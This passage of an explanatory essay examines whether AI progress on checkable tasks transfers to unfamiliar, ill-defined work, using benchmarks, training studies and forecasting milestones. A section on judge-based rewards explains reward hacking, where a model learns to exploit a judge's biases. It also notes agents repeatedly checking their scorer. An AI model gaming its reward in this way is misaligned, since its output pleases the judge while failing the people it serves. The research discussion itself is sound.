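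The best-known attempt to find out is METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025). It introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes half the time. The team also rated its longer tasks on 16 factors that make real work messy, giving one point for each factor present. These included mistakes that could be permanent, a situation that changed during the work, limited resources, a need to look for information, and instructions that didn't explain the scoring.

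Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of similar length. But success rose at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves of the tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half.

The result gives some support to extending the trend, but it covers only a small part of the messiness range. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. The team estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Even the messier half therefore consisted of fairly tidy tasks in software and related fields. The models were also from early 2025 or before.

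In *Against the METR graph*, a critique of the paper, Witkin quotes METR's own list of further differences between its tasks and real work. A program could score every task, no task involved other agents, and few penalized a single mistake. The scoring matters most here, because developers could train a model directly on tasks that a program can score, and the study could not observe progress on tasks that a program cannot score.

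Later evidence points both ways. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the gap is growing. Naam calculates from company data that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on research tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also finds that the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than those estimates predicted.

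Some of that difference has nothing to do with messiness. METR timed skilled people who were new to each piece of software, and an expert who knew it well might have been up to ten times as fast. Adjusting for the full factor of ten would still leave a gap of about three or four times. The benchmark figures are also extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, because the strongest models had become too capable for METR's original tasks to measure. The researchers chose what to delegate, so the company data doesn't follow a fixed set of tasks from month to month. Naam's comparison is good evidence that benchmark task lengths overstate what agents can do unaided inside an AI company, but weaker evidence about whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

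But scores on several measures of messy work have risen quickly. Vending-Bench balances grew about tenfold in a year. Wiblin reports that Anthropic found Claude's success rate on its harder open-ended programming tasks rose from 10% to about 75% in nine months. OpenAI's rates for longer research tasks more than doubled between March and October. None of these measures came with a matched set of clean tasks, so they show that performance on messier work is improving, but not that it is catching up with performance on clean tasks.

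### Why one scale is so hard to find

Better data would not entirely solve the problem, because the answer also depends on how one measures the gap. If success rises from 80% to 90% on a set of clean tasks and from 10% to 20% on a set of messy ones, the gap stays at 70 percentage points, but the ratio between the two success rates falls from 8 to 4.5.

| Measure | Before | After | The gap has |
|---|---|---|---|
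| Difference in success rates | 70 points | 70 points | stayed the same |
| Clean successes for each messy success | 8 | 4.5 | narrowed |
| Messy failures for each clean failure | 4.5 | 8 | widened |

All three rows describe the same results. An investor who can make many attempts and keep the best may care about the second row, because successes on messy tasks have doubled. A hospital that needs reliable work may care more about the third, because failures halved on clean tasks but fell only from 90% to 80% on messy ones.

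Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that the difficulty affects all measures of AI progress. Comparing the sizes of two improvements requires a scale on which each unit always represents the same amount of capability, as a degree Celsius always represents the same difference in temperature. AI benchmarks have no such unit. They can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how much better.

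Measuring tasks by how long people take gives a common unit for clean work, but it suits messy work less well. An engineer with thirty years of harbour experience may choose a good site for the island's ferry in an afternoon, and it isn't obvious whether those years should count towards the task's length. Competent people may also stop at different points because they disagree about when the work is good enough. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America.

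An examiner could measure how much vagueness hurts a model by keeping the job the same and changing only how much of it is spelled out. The examiner would start with a vague request that a good professional had already turned into a precise brief. A model would attempt the job twice, once from the request alone and once from the brief, and experts would judge which result served the client better. If they preferred the result from the brief 90% of the time, the model would have done much worse without it, while 50% would mean the brief made no difference. Repeating the test with each new model would show whether the gap was shrinking, without comparing tasks as different as running a vending machine and solving a coding problem.

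## Whether training on checkable tasks improves work on unclear ones

AI companies can give a model millions of attempts at problems that a program can check, but very few at problems like the island council's. Most forecasts of when AI will meet the criterion therefore depend on carry-over, in which training on some tasks improves a model's work on tasks it did not train on. Progress on proofs and code will soon bring better advice for the council if carry-over is strong, but if it is weak, AI could go on settling famous conjectures for years while its advice hardly improves.

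A commenter on the blog Second Thoughts distinguishes two ways that AI coding could lead to automated AI research: skill at coding may generalise well enough to the rest of a researcher's work, or automated coders may help build systems with the missing skills. Forecasters who doubt both give very different odds for easily checked tasks and messier ones. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time on easily checked software tasks that would take people years or decades, but it puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%.

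### Why RLVR needs cheap marking

RLVR requires marking a very large number of answers. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models for only 200 steps, but each step used 512 problems with 16 attempts at each, so a program had to mark about 1.6 million answers. A person spending five minutes on each answer would need about 68 years of full-time work.

The marks also have to differ from one another. The training method in that study, called GRPO, compares attempts at the same problem. An attempt with reward r counts towards the update in proportion to

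(r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If three of the sixteen attempts pass and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each pass counts for about +2.1 and each failure for about −0.5. If all sixteen fail, the program has nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing from that problem. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt will pass at least once in 81% of groups of sixteen, but one with a 0.1% chance will do so in fewer than 2%. A hard task graded only once, at the end, is therefore almost useless for training until the model can sometimes do it.

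Developers can get more training signal from each attempt by scoring its intermediate steps, a method that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls process rewards. But someone has to know which steps are good, and that can be hard to tell when the task is unclear. For example, another survey of the sandbank might be progress or might just put off the decision.

### When the reward is an opinion

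A developer without an answer key can use a judge instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. Its score serves as the reward. A developer can also write a rubric and have a model mark each answer against it.

Such a reward can be imperfect, but according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* it must be reliable enough that optimising it improves the real task. Even in mathematics, a marking program may reject a correct answer because its format is unexpected. A judge's opinion can fail more seriously as a reward, because training steers the model towards whatever the judge overrates.

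Suppose a judge's score is a plan's real quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. Plans that score two points above average will then be, on average, only one point better than the typical plan. If big errors are more common than big differences in quality, the highest scores will come mostly from errors. Over a million attempts, the model can also learn what causes the errors. If the judge favors plans that mention consulting residents, the model will soon mention it in every plan, even those for uninhabited islands.

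Researchers call this reward hacking. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) warns that hand-designed rewards and rewards that come only from a model are both vulnerable to it. The usual defence is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model's answers drift from those it gave before training. A large penalty limits the hacking but also how much the model can learn.

### The case that skills will carry over

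Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the best-known argument that training on checkable tasks carries over strongly to unclear ones in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He compared reinforcement learning with the early history of pretraining. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of text, mostly fiction as Amodei remembers it, and getting better at that text did little for other kinds. The models began to generalise only with GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on a wide range of web pages. Reinforcement learning started just as narrowly, with mathematics competitions. Developers then added code and are now adding many other tasks, so Amodei expects it to generalise too.

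Patel, drawing on the views of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objected that a system with the core of human learning would not need one specially built environment to learn Excel and another to learn PowerPoint. Amodei granted that people learn from far less data than models do, and called this a real puzzle. He guessed that the difference wouldn't matter, because models start out much closer to a blank slate than people do and, once trained, adapt well to the material they are given.

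The comparison with GPT-2 is weakest for vague tasks, which matter most for the criterion. Broadening pretraining was easy because any web page already contains the right answers, the next tokens. Broadening reinforcement learning to vague tasks requires a judge for each new kind of task. Amodei does not limit the method to checkable tasks, and he counts the more subjective rewards of RLHF among the goals that can scale. His argument therefore depends on either judges good enough to train on or gains that carry over from tasks with an answer key to tasks without one.

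A second argument is that vague tasks consist largely of checkable parts. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Zvi Mowshowitz says that more things are verifiable than it seems, once one includes the components of a task and their combination. In his view, a model needs verification for the tasks it trains on, but then often works well on others, if somewhat less well. The island example partly fits this argument, since a program can check a forecast of the sandbank's movement against old charts, or a ferry timetable against the tides. But checking every part of a plan for a road does not reveal that the islanders wanted a ferry. Herbert Simon's architect worked in much the same way, and a requirement that nobody recalled could still spoil the house.

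Training on checkable tasks may also teach habits that help on all kinds of tasks, such as breaking a job into parts, checking one's own work and dropping a method that isn't working. These habits matter most on long jobs, where even a tiny error rate can ruin the result, as it can on the Tower of Hanoi.

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, turned a similar intuition into numbers for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. Eli Lifland reasons that a long project with clear feedback already contains many stretches without any, so a system that can complete it should not find vaguer projects much harder. The pair asked how much more progress a system would need if it could do month-long coding projects with tests and clear instructions, and then had to work from "only a vague high-level description". Measured in months of progress at the 2024 rate, the answers were:

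| Forecaster | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | 6 | 0.8 to 45 |
| Nikola Jurkovic | 3 | 0.5 to 18 |
| Two professional forecasters at FutureSearch | 18.3 | 1.7 to 58 |

With little data to go on, Lifland started from how much worse AI agents do on a set of research engineering tasks when they can't make several attempts and keep the best-scoring one. He then multiplied by two guesses, one for how much vaguer real work is and one for how much of the difficulty a system would already have overcome. He also gave reasons to distrust the result. Benchmark progress had kept surprising him while its effect on real work fell short of what he expected, and systems might be succeeding on checkable tasks by trying many things and seeing what works, which doesn't help on tasks that give no feedback.

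### The case that they won't

The opposing view is that pretraining gives a model broad knowledge and a modest ability to reason, and RLVR adds strong skill only in the subjects it covers. That skill extends to problems the model has never seen within those subjects, but on problems further from the training tasks, performance falls back towards the level that pretraining gave it.

Recent history gives this view some support. Around 2023, Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, whether a system that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be able to do anything a person can. Sanderson expected winning gold to be one more benchmark. In June 2026, he told Patel that the problems are meant to require creativity but that "you really can train for a lot of them". By then AI had won gold, but office work still needed people. Models had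 improved at office work in the meantime, though, and it is unclear how much of that came from training on mathematics.

AI agents have also relied on their scorers much more than people do. The FutureSearch forecasters note that on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, two kinds of agent checked their score 25 and 37 times an hour, while human experts checked about three times. Much of the agents' progress came from adjusting the starting settings and checking the score again. The agents date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may rely less on the scorer.

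Real work is also hard to turn into a training environment. RLVR has to restart the same task repeatedly from the same point, but real situations can't be reset to try different plans. The FutureSearch forecasters add that a job may involve dozens of people whose goals are unclear and keep changing. Patel's favourite example is his video editor, who takes about six months to learn what he and his audience like. A company could build a simulated client with hidden tastes, but the model would learn only the tastes the programmer thought of.

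Some work can't be judged reliably for decades. Patel illustrates this with the history of astronomy in *Terence Tao*, an interview with the mathematician. Copernicus put the planets on circular paths around the sun, and his model predicted their positions less accurately than Ptolemy's older earth-centred one. A training program that rewarded accurate predictions would have scored Copernicus's model lower. Johannes Kepler, who later found the true shape of the orbits, first worked on a beautiful but mistaken theory that fitted the five regular solids between the planets. Patel argues that we can't describe the judgement that led people to keep pursuing the better idea well enough to put it into a reinforcement learning loop.

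The same difficulty affects strategy in business or government, where results may take ten years to appear and depend heavily on luck. People don't learn strategy mainly from the results of their own ten-year plans either, since few live to see more than four or five. They learn from history, advice and quicker decisions that resemble the slow ones. The missing reward rules out one way for a model to learn strategy, but leaves open whether it could learn as people do.

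### What training on mathematics did to other skills

Researchers can test carry-over directly by training a model on one kind of task and testing it on others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion weights, on mathematics alone. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers, and the other by imitating worked solutions from a larger model. The table gives the percentage scores.

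| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

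Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved all these scores, while imitation damaged several. The team's transfer index divides the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. For the reinforcement learning copy, the index is about 80% on other reasoning tests and 29% on tests that need little reasoning. But relative gains give great weight to tests on which the model started with low scores. ACPBench accounts for almost nine tenths of the first group's gain, and CoQA for almost nine tenths of the second's. Scores for following instructions, which is closer to what vague work requires, hardly changed.

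A very low starting score may also mean that the untrained model didn't present its answers in the required format. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, and the model's score on MATH-500 rose from 13% to 65%. Most of the increase came in a first stage of imitation, which brought the score to 55%, and part of the increase came from the model learning to put its answer in the place the marking program checked.

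Cheng and colleagues used Huan's problems to repeat the mathematics training on two models. Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one got better and the other got worse, so a result from one model is a poor guide to results from another. Gemma had already learned to follow instructions and Qwen had not, which may account for some of the difference.

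The team compared Qwen's solutions before and after training on 240 questions. The average number of distinct approaches in up to 16 attempts fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used an approach absent from the original model's 16 attempts, though a larger sample might have included it.

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model chooses each approach. In a simplified mathematical model, training in the end keeps only the approaches that the training tasks support most strongly and preserves their relative frequencies. The chance of choosing an approach that works on a new task then becomes

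P(supported and works) / P(supported)

with both probabilities taken from before training. Suppose a model that gets a vague request starts calculating 50% of the time, looks for a similar case 30% of the time and questions the request 20% of the time. If mathematics training supports only the first two, the chance of looking for a similar case rises to 30/80, or 37.5%, which helps whenever that is the right thing to do. The chance of questioning the request falls to zero. A real training run would stop well short of this limit. But mathematics problems almost never reward a model for asking whether the question is the right one, and ill-defined problems often require exactly that.

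Several other experiments find that carry-over is selective:

- **Time spent training.** *Breaking Barriers* (2025) tested a model after every 100 steps of mathematics training. Mathematics scores kept rising and scores elsewhere kept slipping until both levelled off. The early changes were small, at +1.7 and −0.3 points.
- **Kind of task.** In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training a 4-billion-weight model on logic problems raised its logic score from 21% to 98%. Training it on science raised the same score by less than four points. Science was more receptive, gaining 13 points from training on logic.
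- **Difficulty.** *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found, with a 32-billion-weight model, that training in other fields helped with easier tests and with subjects that pretraining had covered well. It did little for harder ones, including ARC-AGI.
- **Closeness.** *REASONING GYM* (2025) trained and tested within the same category of problem and found gains of 6.3% in arithmetic and 11.7% in algebra.

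These results mostly fit the view that reinforcement learning brings out abilities the model already gained in pretraining, but they don't settle whether this is true of the leading models. The experiments used small models and short training runs, typically on one or two subjects, while Amodei's claim is about training on a very wide range of tasks. Nearly all the tests also had an answer key, so they measured whether gains carried over to unfamiliar subjects and provided little evidence about ill-defined problems.

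### Training with a judge instead of an answer key

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, came closer to the question by also testing open-ended conversation. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each and varied both the prompts and the source of the reward. For some copies, a program or small model compared final answers with a key, while for others a reward model scored the whole response without seeing a key. The table shows each copy's mathematics scores and how often an AI judge preferred its responses to a reference model's on the two conversation tests.

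| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, answer key | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Questions from many fields, answer key | 77.6% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training only on mathematics problems with an answer key made the model far better at conversation, so gains on checkable tasks carried over to open-ended ones. It also raised one programming score from 58.5% to 82.9%. Training directly on chat was much more efficient, though. A run on only 1,000 chat prompts, with a quarter of the training steps, reached 34.8% on AlpacaEval, slightly more than the full mathematics run.

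General-Reasoner, another team's version of the same base model, was trained on about 230,000 checkable questions from many fields, 46 times as many as Yin's copies. It scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval, almost the same as the copy trained on 5,000 mathematics problems. The additional subjects and data produced no visible improvement in open-ended conversation. This comparison bears directly on Amodei's argument, but all of the questions had short answers, and he has in mind a wider range of activities, such as using a computer for hours.

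Part of the reward model's advantage could have come from similar biases in the AI system that trained the model and the one that marked it. Yin and colleagues therefore had a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, mark three of the copies again. Chat training's lead over mathematics training on AlpacaEval shrank from 31 points to 13, but the order stayed the same. Chat training also kept its lead on Arena-Hard after an adjustment for length and formatting. No human judges took part, so a bias shared by all these systems remains possible.

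Answering a chat prompt is also very different from advising the council. The prompts were open-ended but short, the model replied only once, and its answers had no real consequences. The study did not try long tasks or models that reason at length before answering. Its main lesson for frontier developers is that they can train on vague tasks directly, as long as the judge is good enough, instead of waiting for gains in mathematics to carry over. Mixing the two kinds of prompt under one reward model kept the gains in mathematics. The study did not test whether any judge is good enough for month-long projects.

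### Can better research make up for weak carry-over?

Patel doubts that present models are general but expects their narrow skills to lead to general ones. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". He argues that AI research is closer to mathematics than to editing because it has many measurable goals, such as how well a model predicts text it was not trained on. He says improvements found by pursuing such goals tend to be general. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to beat existing systems at translation, and it also worked for nearly everything else. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he adds that persistent trial and error is more useful in AI research than in mathematics, where the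 aim is understanding and settling a conjecture may not provide it.

Cindy Wu, whose objection Patel answers, replied that somebody has to define a metric before a system can be trained to improve on it, and that turning fuzzy aims into metrics nobody can game is most of the work of building general AI. Patel proposes some metrics that would be hard to game, including how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen. ARC-AGI-3 measures roughly that, and near-perfect scores on it in 2026 did not give him an AI that could work as his editor. His argument is stronger for learning methods. A more efficient way of learning could help with editing even if its inventors tested it only on games, though they would have to try it on editing to find out.

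### Collecting tasks for every kind of work

Companies may not need skills to carry over from checkable tasks to unclear ones if they can collect training tasks for each kind of work that customers will pay for. A market for such tasks already exists. Labelbox, which sponsors Patel's podcast, advertises a network of experts who build reinforcement learning tasks and environments, as well as rubrics for any field.

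In Burry, Clark and colleagues' *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark recalls that in 2017 most people expected general AI to come from agents that started with no knowledge and practised on harder and harder tasks. That approach produced superhuman players of Go, StarCraft and Dota 2, but they were superhuman only at what they had practised. Today's agents start from a pretrained model, so they have much more knowledge to draw on when the task changes.

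A system trained task by task would not meet the criterion by doing practised work well, because each new training environment makes another kind of work familiar. Employers whose work is mostly routine could use such a system and would have no practical need for one that met the criterion. The criterion would still matter in a new kind of crisis or a new science, where nobody has had time to build a training environment.

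The ill-defined half of the criterion may be easier to train for than the unfamiliar half. A developer could write thousands of deliberately vague requests, each from a simulated client with hidden wishes, and reward the model for finding out what the client wants. Although the developer would know the goal, the model would still get practice at asking questions, noticing gaps and deciding when to stop. That practice might not carry over to clients unlike any the developer had imagined.

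An AI system might also build its own practice tasks when it meets something new. For the island, it could simulate the sandbank and the traffic, write a marking scheme and train on the result before giving any advice. A system that did this well on many new problems would have a good claim to meet the criterion, because it would be supplying the missing goal and test itself. Writing the marking scheme would be harder than building the simulation, because the system would have to decide how much keeping the village school open is worth. If it got that wrong, more practice would make it better at reaching the wrong goal.

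Developers could test for carry-over by keeping one kind of work, such as event planning, out of training and measuring the model's performance on it as they increase the number of other kinds from ten to a hundred to a thousand. If Amodei is right, the event-planning score should rise well above what pretraining alone gives, whereas the sceptics would expect it to stay near that level until event planning is added to the training set.

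## Choosing an event that can be dated

Even if the event-planning score rose well above what pretraining alone gives, nobody could name the day on which AI met the criterion, because no agreed observation would settle the matter. Most forecasters therefore date a more definite proxy event instead, and readers have to judge how closely that event tracks the ability they care about.

The forecast date depends mainly on how much unfamiliar, ill-defined work the event requires, but also on the kind of event. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes between the time until a system with some ability exists, the time until it affects the physical world, and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

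### Two lists of tests

Metaculus, a website where people submit forecasts and earn points for accuracy, runs two of the most cited questions about general AI. The easier one began as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?* Its target later became the first "weakly general AI system", the wording in Metaculus (2023). In the original rules, a single system has to do four things:

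1. Reliably pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize", in which judges try to tell a program from a person.
2. Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which uses sentences whose pronouns only make sense to a reader with some common sense.
3. Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
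4. Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified" enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question, so four specialist programs joined together wouldn't qualify. A public demonstration or a credible statement from the developers settles the question. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author vote on it.

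Almost nothing on this list is ill-defined. The exam and the pronoun questions have answer keys, and the game has a fixed number of rooms. Two clauses limit practice to keep some novelty, but the exam limit no longer works well. A model trained on much of the web has probably read more than ten SAT exams, and only its developer could check. The question could therefore stay open long after AI could do everything on the list. In the play-money Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one person bet on "no" because of the Atari game and the "unified" clause. When that market opened, the Metaculus community's estimate was 18 October 2025.

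The harder question is about the first "general AI system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* copies the Metaculus rules, which require the system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, assemble a model car from its instructions, answer exam questions on many subjects and solve programming problems. A judge in the Turing test could in principle bring up the island's road, but the judge is looking for signs of a machine, and a system that produced an excellent plan in ten seconds would reveal itself as one.

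Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the concern that a rigid model, unable to create new capabilities for itself, might still satisfy the Metaculus question's rules. Defenders of the two-part criterion would make a similar complaint. Bettors put the chance that the question is too weak at 76%, though they staked very little.

The Metaculus page that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 shows an estimate of September 2032 from about 1,800 forecasters. Manifold's copy of the question shows 2036, but that figure is an expected value. A few very late dates shift an average much more than a median, so the two crowds may disagree by less than the difference between these figures.

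### Events inside an AI company

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, prefers events that would change how AI companies work. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines Automated Coder (AC) as the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the same milestone as full automation of coding, which is a stronger condition.

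Suppose an AI system writes ordinary code fifty times as fast as a company's engineers but fails at one difficult job in ten. If the company had to choose between them, it might keep the system and accept the failures, even though the engineers were still well worth their salaries. It would also keep its researchers and managers, who could continue turning vague requests into specifications. AC therefore requires a system to handle a good deal of unfamiliar code, but people can still supply many of the goals.

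The group's next milestone involves less of that help. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) as AI that the company would rather rely on entirely for its research than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Such a system has to decide which experiments are worth running, so SAR is much closer to the criterion than AC is. But SAR covers only one field, which has many measurable goals. A company might also prefer thousands of copies running cheap experiments to a human team with better judgement.

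Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is the broadest of the three. The April definition is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Taken literally, this includes advising the island council, and it is stricter than the criterion, since most people who handle unfamiliar problems are not top experts. Its weakness is that "virtually all" allows a few exceptions, which could be exactly the unfamiliar, ill-defined tasks. In November, the group also described TED-AI as able to automate all white-collar work. Most white-collar workers are not top experts, so anyone comparing the April and November forecasts should check which description the forecasters had in mind.

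Outsiders would struggle to tell that AC or SAR had arrived. Both depend on whether a company would choose to keep its staff or its AI, but no company has to choose, and the evidence about what it would choose is private. In the autumn of 2026, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to estimate how much faster its AI progress had become. They concluded that it was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Lifland and colleagues note that METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Given that much uncertainty after 11 weeks inside the company, people may still disagree about whether AC has arrived months after it does.

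The newest published AC medians come from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In August, they gave these dates, partly from models that extrapolate trends:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
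| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

By November the group expected SAR in 2027, so its AC dates have presumably moved earlier too. Its forecasters gave TED-AI between a 35% and a 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Mowshowitz put the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

All of these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, which readers can easily miss. The AI Futures Project admitted in August that it had not been clear about whether its forecasts made this assumption. Its documentation implied that they described what would really happen, while some of its forecasters were assuming no deliberate slowdown. It has since adopted that assumption, so if a government paused AI development for three years, that would not prove the forecasts wrong.

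### Measuring generality in hours

Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) replaces the single event with a scale. A system is a t-AGI if it outperforms most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each one. A one-second AGI can recognise objects in pictures and answer trivia questions. A one-hour AGI can sit exams, give legal opinions and learn the rules of new games, and a one-month AGI can found startups and make scientific discoveries. Ngo thought a one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything. The scale resembles METR's time horizon, but a model reaches a given time horizon by succeeding half the time on a particular set of tasks, whereas a t-AGI has to beat most experts at most cognitive tasks.

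Longer tasks tend to be less well defined, since nobody can specify a month's work in full. They can also take a system further from its training data, which Ngo gives as one reason they are hard for language models. But a long task isn't necessarily a novel one. A commenter on Ngo's post compared two jobs that might each take a person a month. The commenter thought AI might soon be able to summarise a 10,000-page book, but that language models would need new breakthroughs to work out the design principles of a new and peculiar kind of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) when nothing on the internet closely resembled it.

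Ngo replied that the lidar project just requires a one-month AGI, and that AI would become able to do different one-month tasks closer together in time than people expected, though not all at once. The definition still allows a system to fail on many tasks as long as it outperforms people on most. If unfamiliar problems make up a tenth of all month-long tasks, a system could be a one-month AGI without solving any of them. Another commenter similarly described an AI that could do every existing profession but lacked the training data to learn a new one, so people would still be needed for it.

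Forecasters rarely date t-AGI directly. Ngo's rough guess in 2023 was that in six or seven years, around 2029 or 2030, AI would act coherently over several days.

### What the surveys asked

The 69-year gap between medians comes from a survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues ran for AI Impacts in 2023 and published in 2024. The median date was 2047 for machines that could do every task better than people, and 2116 for machines that could do every occupation better. Slow adoption by employers should explain less of the gap than Sarma and colleagues suggest, because Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption.

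Occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do more or less every occupation. Respondents may have given the 69 extra years because they pictured different work when they read "occupation" than when they read "task", perhaps a mayor's working week, much of it spent deciding what needs doing, rather than translating a contract. If so, part of the gap reflects how much harder they expected ill-defined work to be, though their answers alone can't confirm this.

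The forecasts from the 2023 survey are now old, but it was still the latest large survey of AI researchers in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. A survey one year earlier had put the two dates at 2060 and 2164, so the first moved by 13 years and the second by 48 in a single year.

A smaller and newer study, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events such as elections and wars) how their forecasts would change if particular events happened. When asked to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects, the experts raised their median chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress to 20.5%, and the superforecasters raised theirs to 18%. Supposing that AI had beaten people on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench made little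 difference, because many already expected that by 2027 and so would learn little from it. The month-long projects changed the forecasts more, but they are much harder to grade.

Accuracy also depends on who is forecasting. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, AI experts somewhat less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. A reader would have done fairly well by assuming that whatever the leaders promised within six months would take six to eighteen. This is a reason to move the dates in older surveys earlier, at least for the kinds of progress that have been scored. It gives less guidance on the criterion, because nobody has been able to score forecasts of it.

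### Comparing the proxies

The ratings below are judgements about what the wording of each definition requires.

| Event | Unfamiliar problems | Ill-defined problems | Could outsiders tell? | Newest median (date of forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Few | Almost none | Mostly, except for the limit on training data | October 2025 (made before then) |
| General AI (Metaculus) | Some, if judges ask for them | Few | Yes | September 2032 (March 2026) |
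| Automated Coder | Some | Some | Hardly | November 2027 to January 2030 (August 2026) |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Many, in one field | Many, in one field | Hardly | 2027 (November 2026) |
| TED-AI | Many | Many | Only after wide use or testing | Around the end of 2027 (November 2026) |
| One-month AGI | Depends on the tasks | Many | Only with a very large test | None |
| Better than people at every task | Many | Many | Only after wide use or testing | 2047 (2023) |
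| Better than people at every occupation | Many | Many | Only after wide use or testing | 2116 (2023) |

The events that outsiders could most easily confirm are those that require the least unfamiliar, ill-defined work. A forecaster can still use one of them, provided that the step from the proxy to the criterion is explicit. If E is the proxy event and C is AI meeting the criterion, both by the same date, then

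P(C) = P(E) × P(C | E) + P(not E) × P(C | not E)

Suppose someone gives AC a 70% chance of happening by the end of 2030. They also give AI a 40% chance of meeting the criterion by then if AC happens, and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Their overall probability for the criterion is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 30%. Quoting the 70% as their probability of general AI would more than double that figure. People who disagree about carry-over should be debating the 40%, but published timelines seldom give a probability of this kind.

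### A rule for the criterion itself

A forecaster could instead write a resolution rule for the criterion, as a Metaculus question would need. This is worth doing even for someone else's vague forecast. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* first had to define the phrase precisely enough for events to prove the prediction true or false. Under its definition, it estimated the chance at around 6%.

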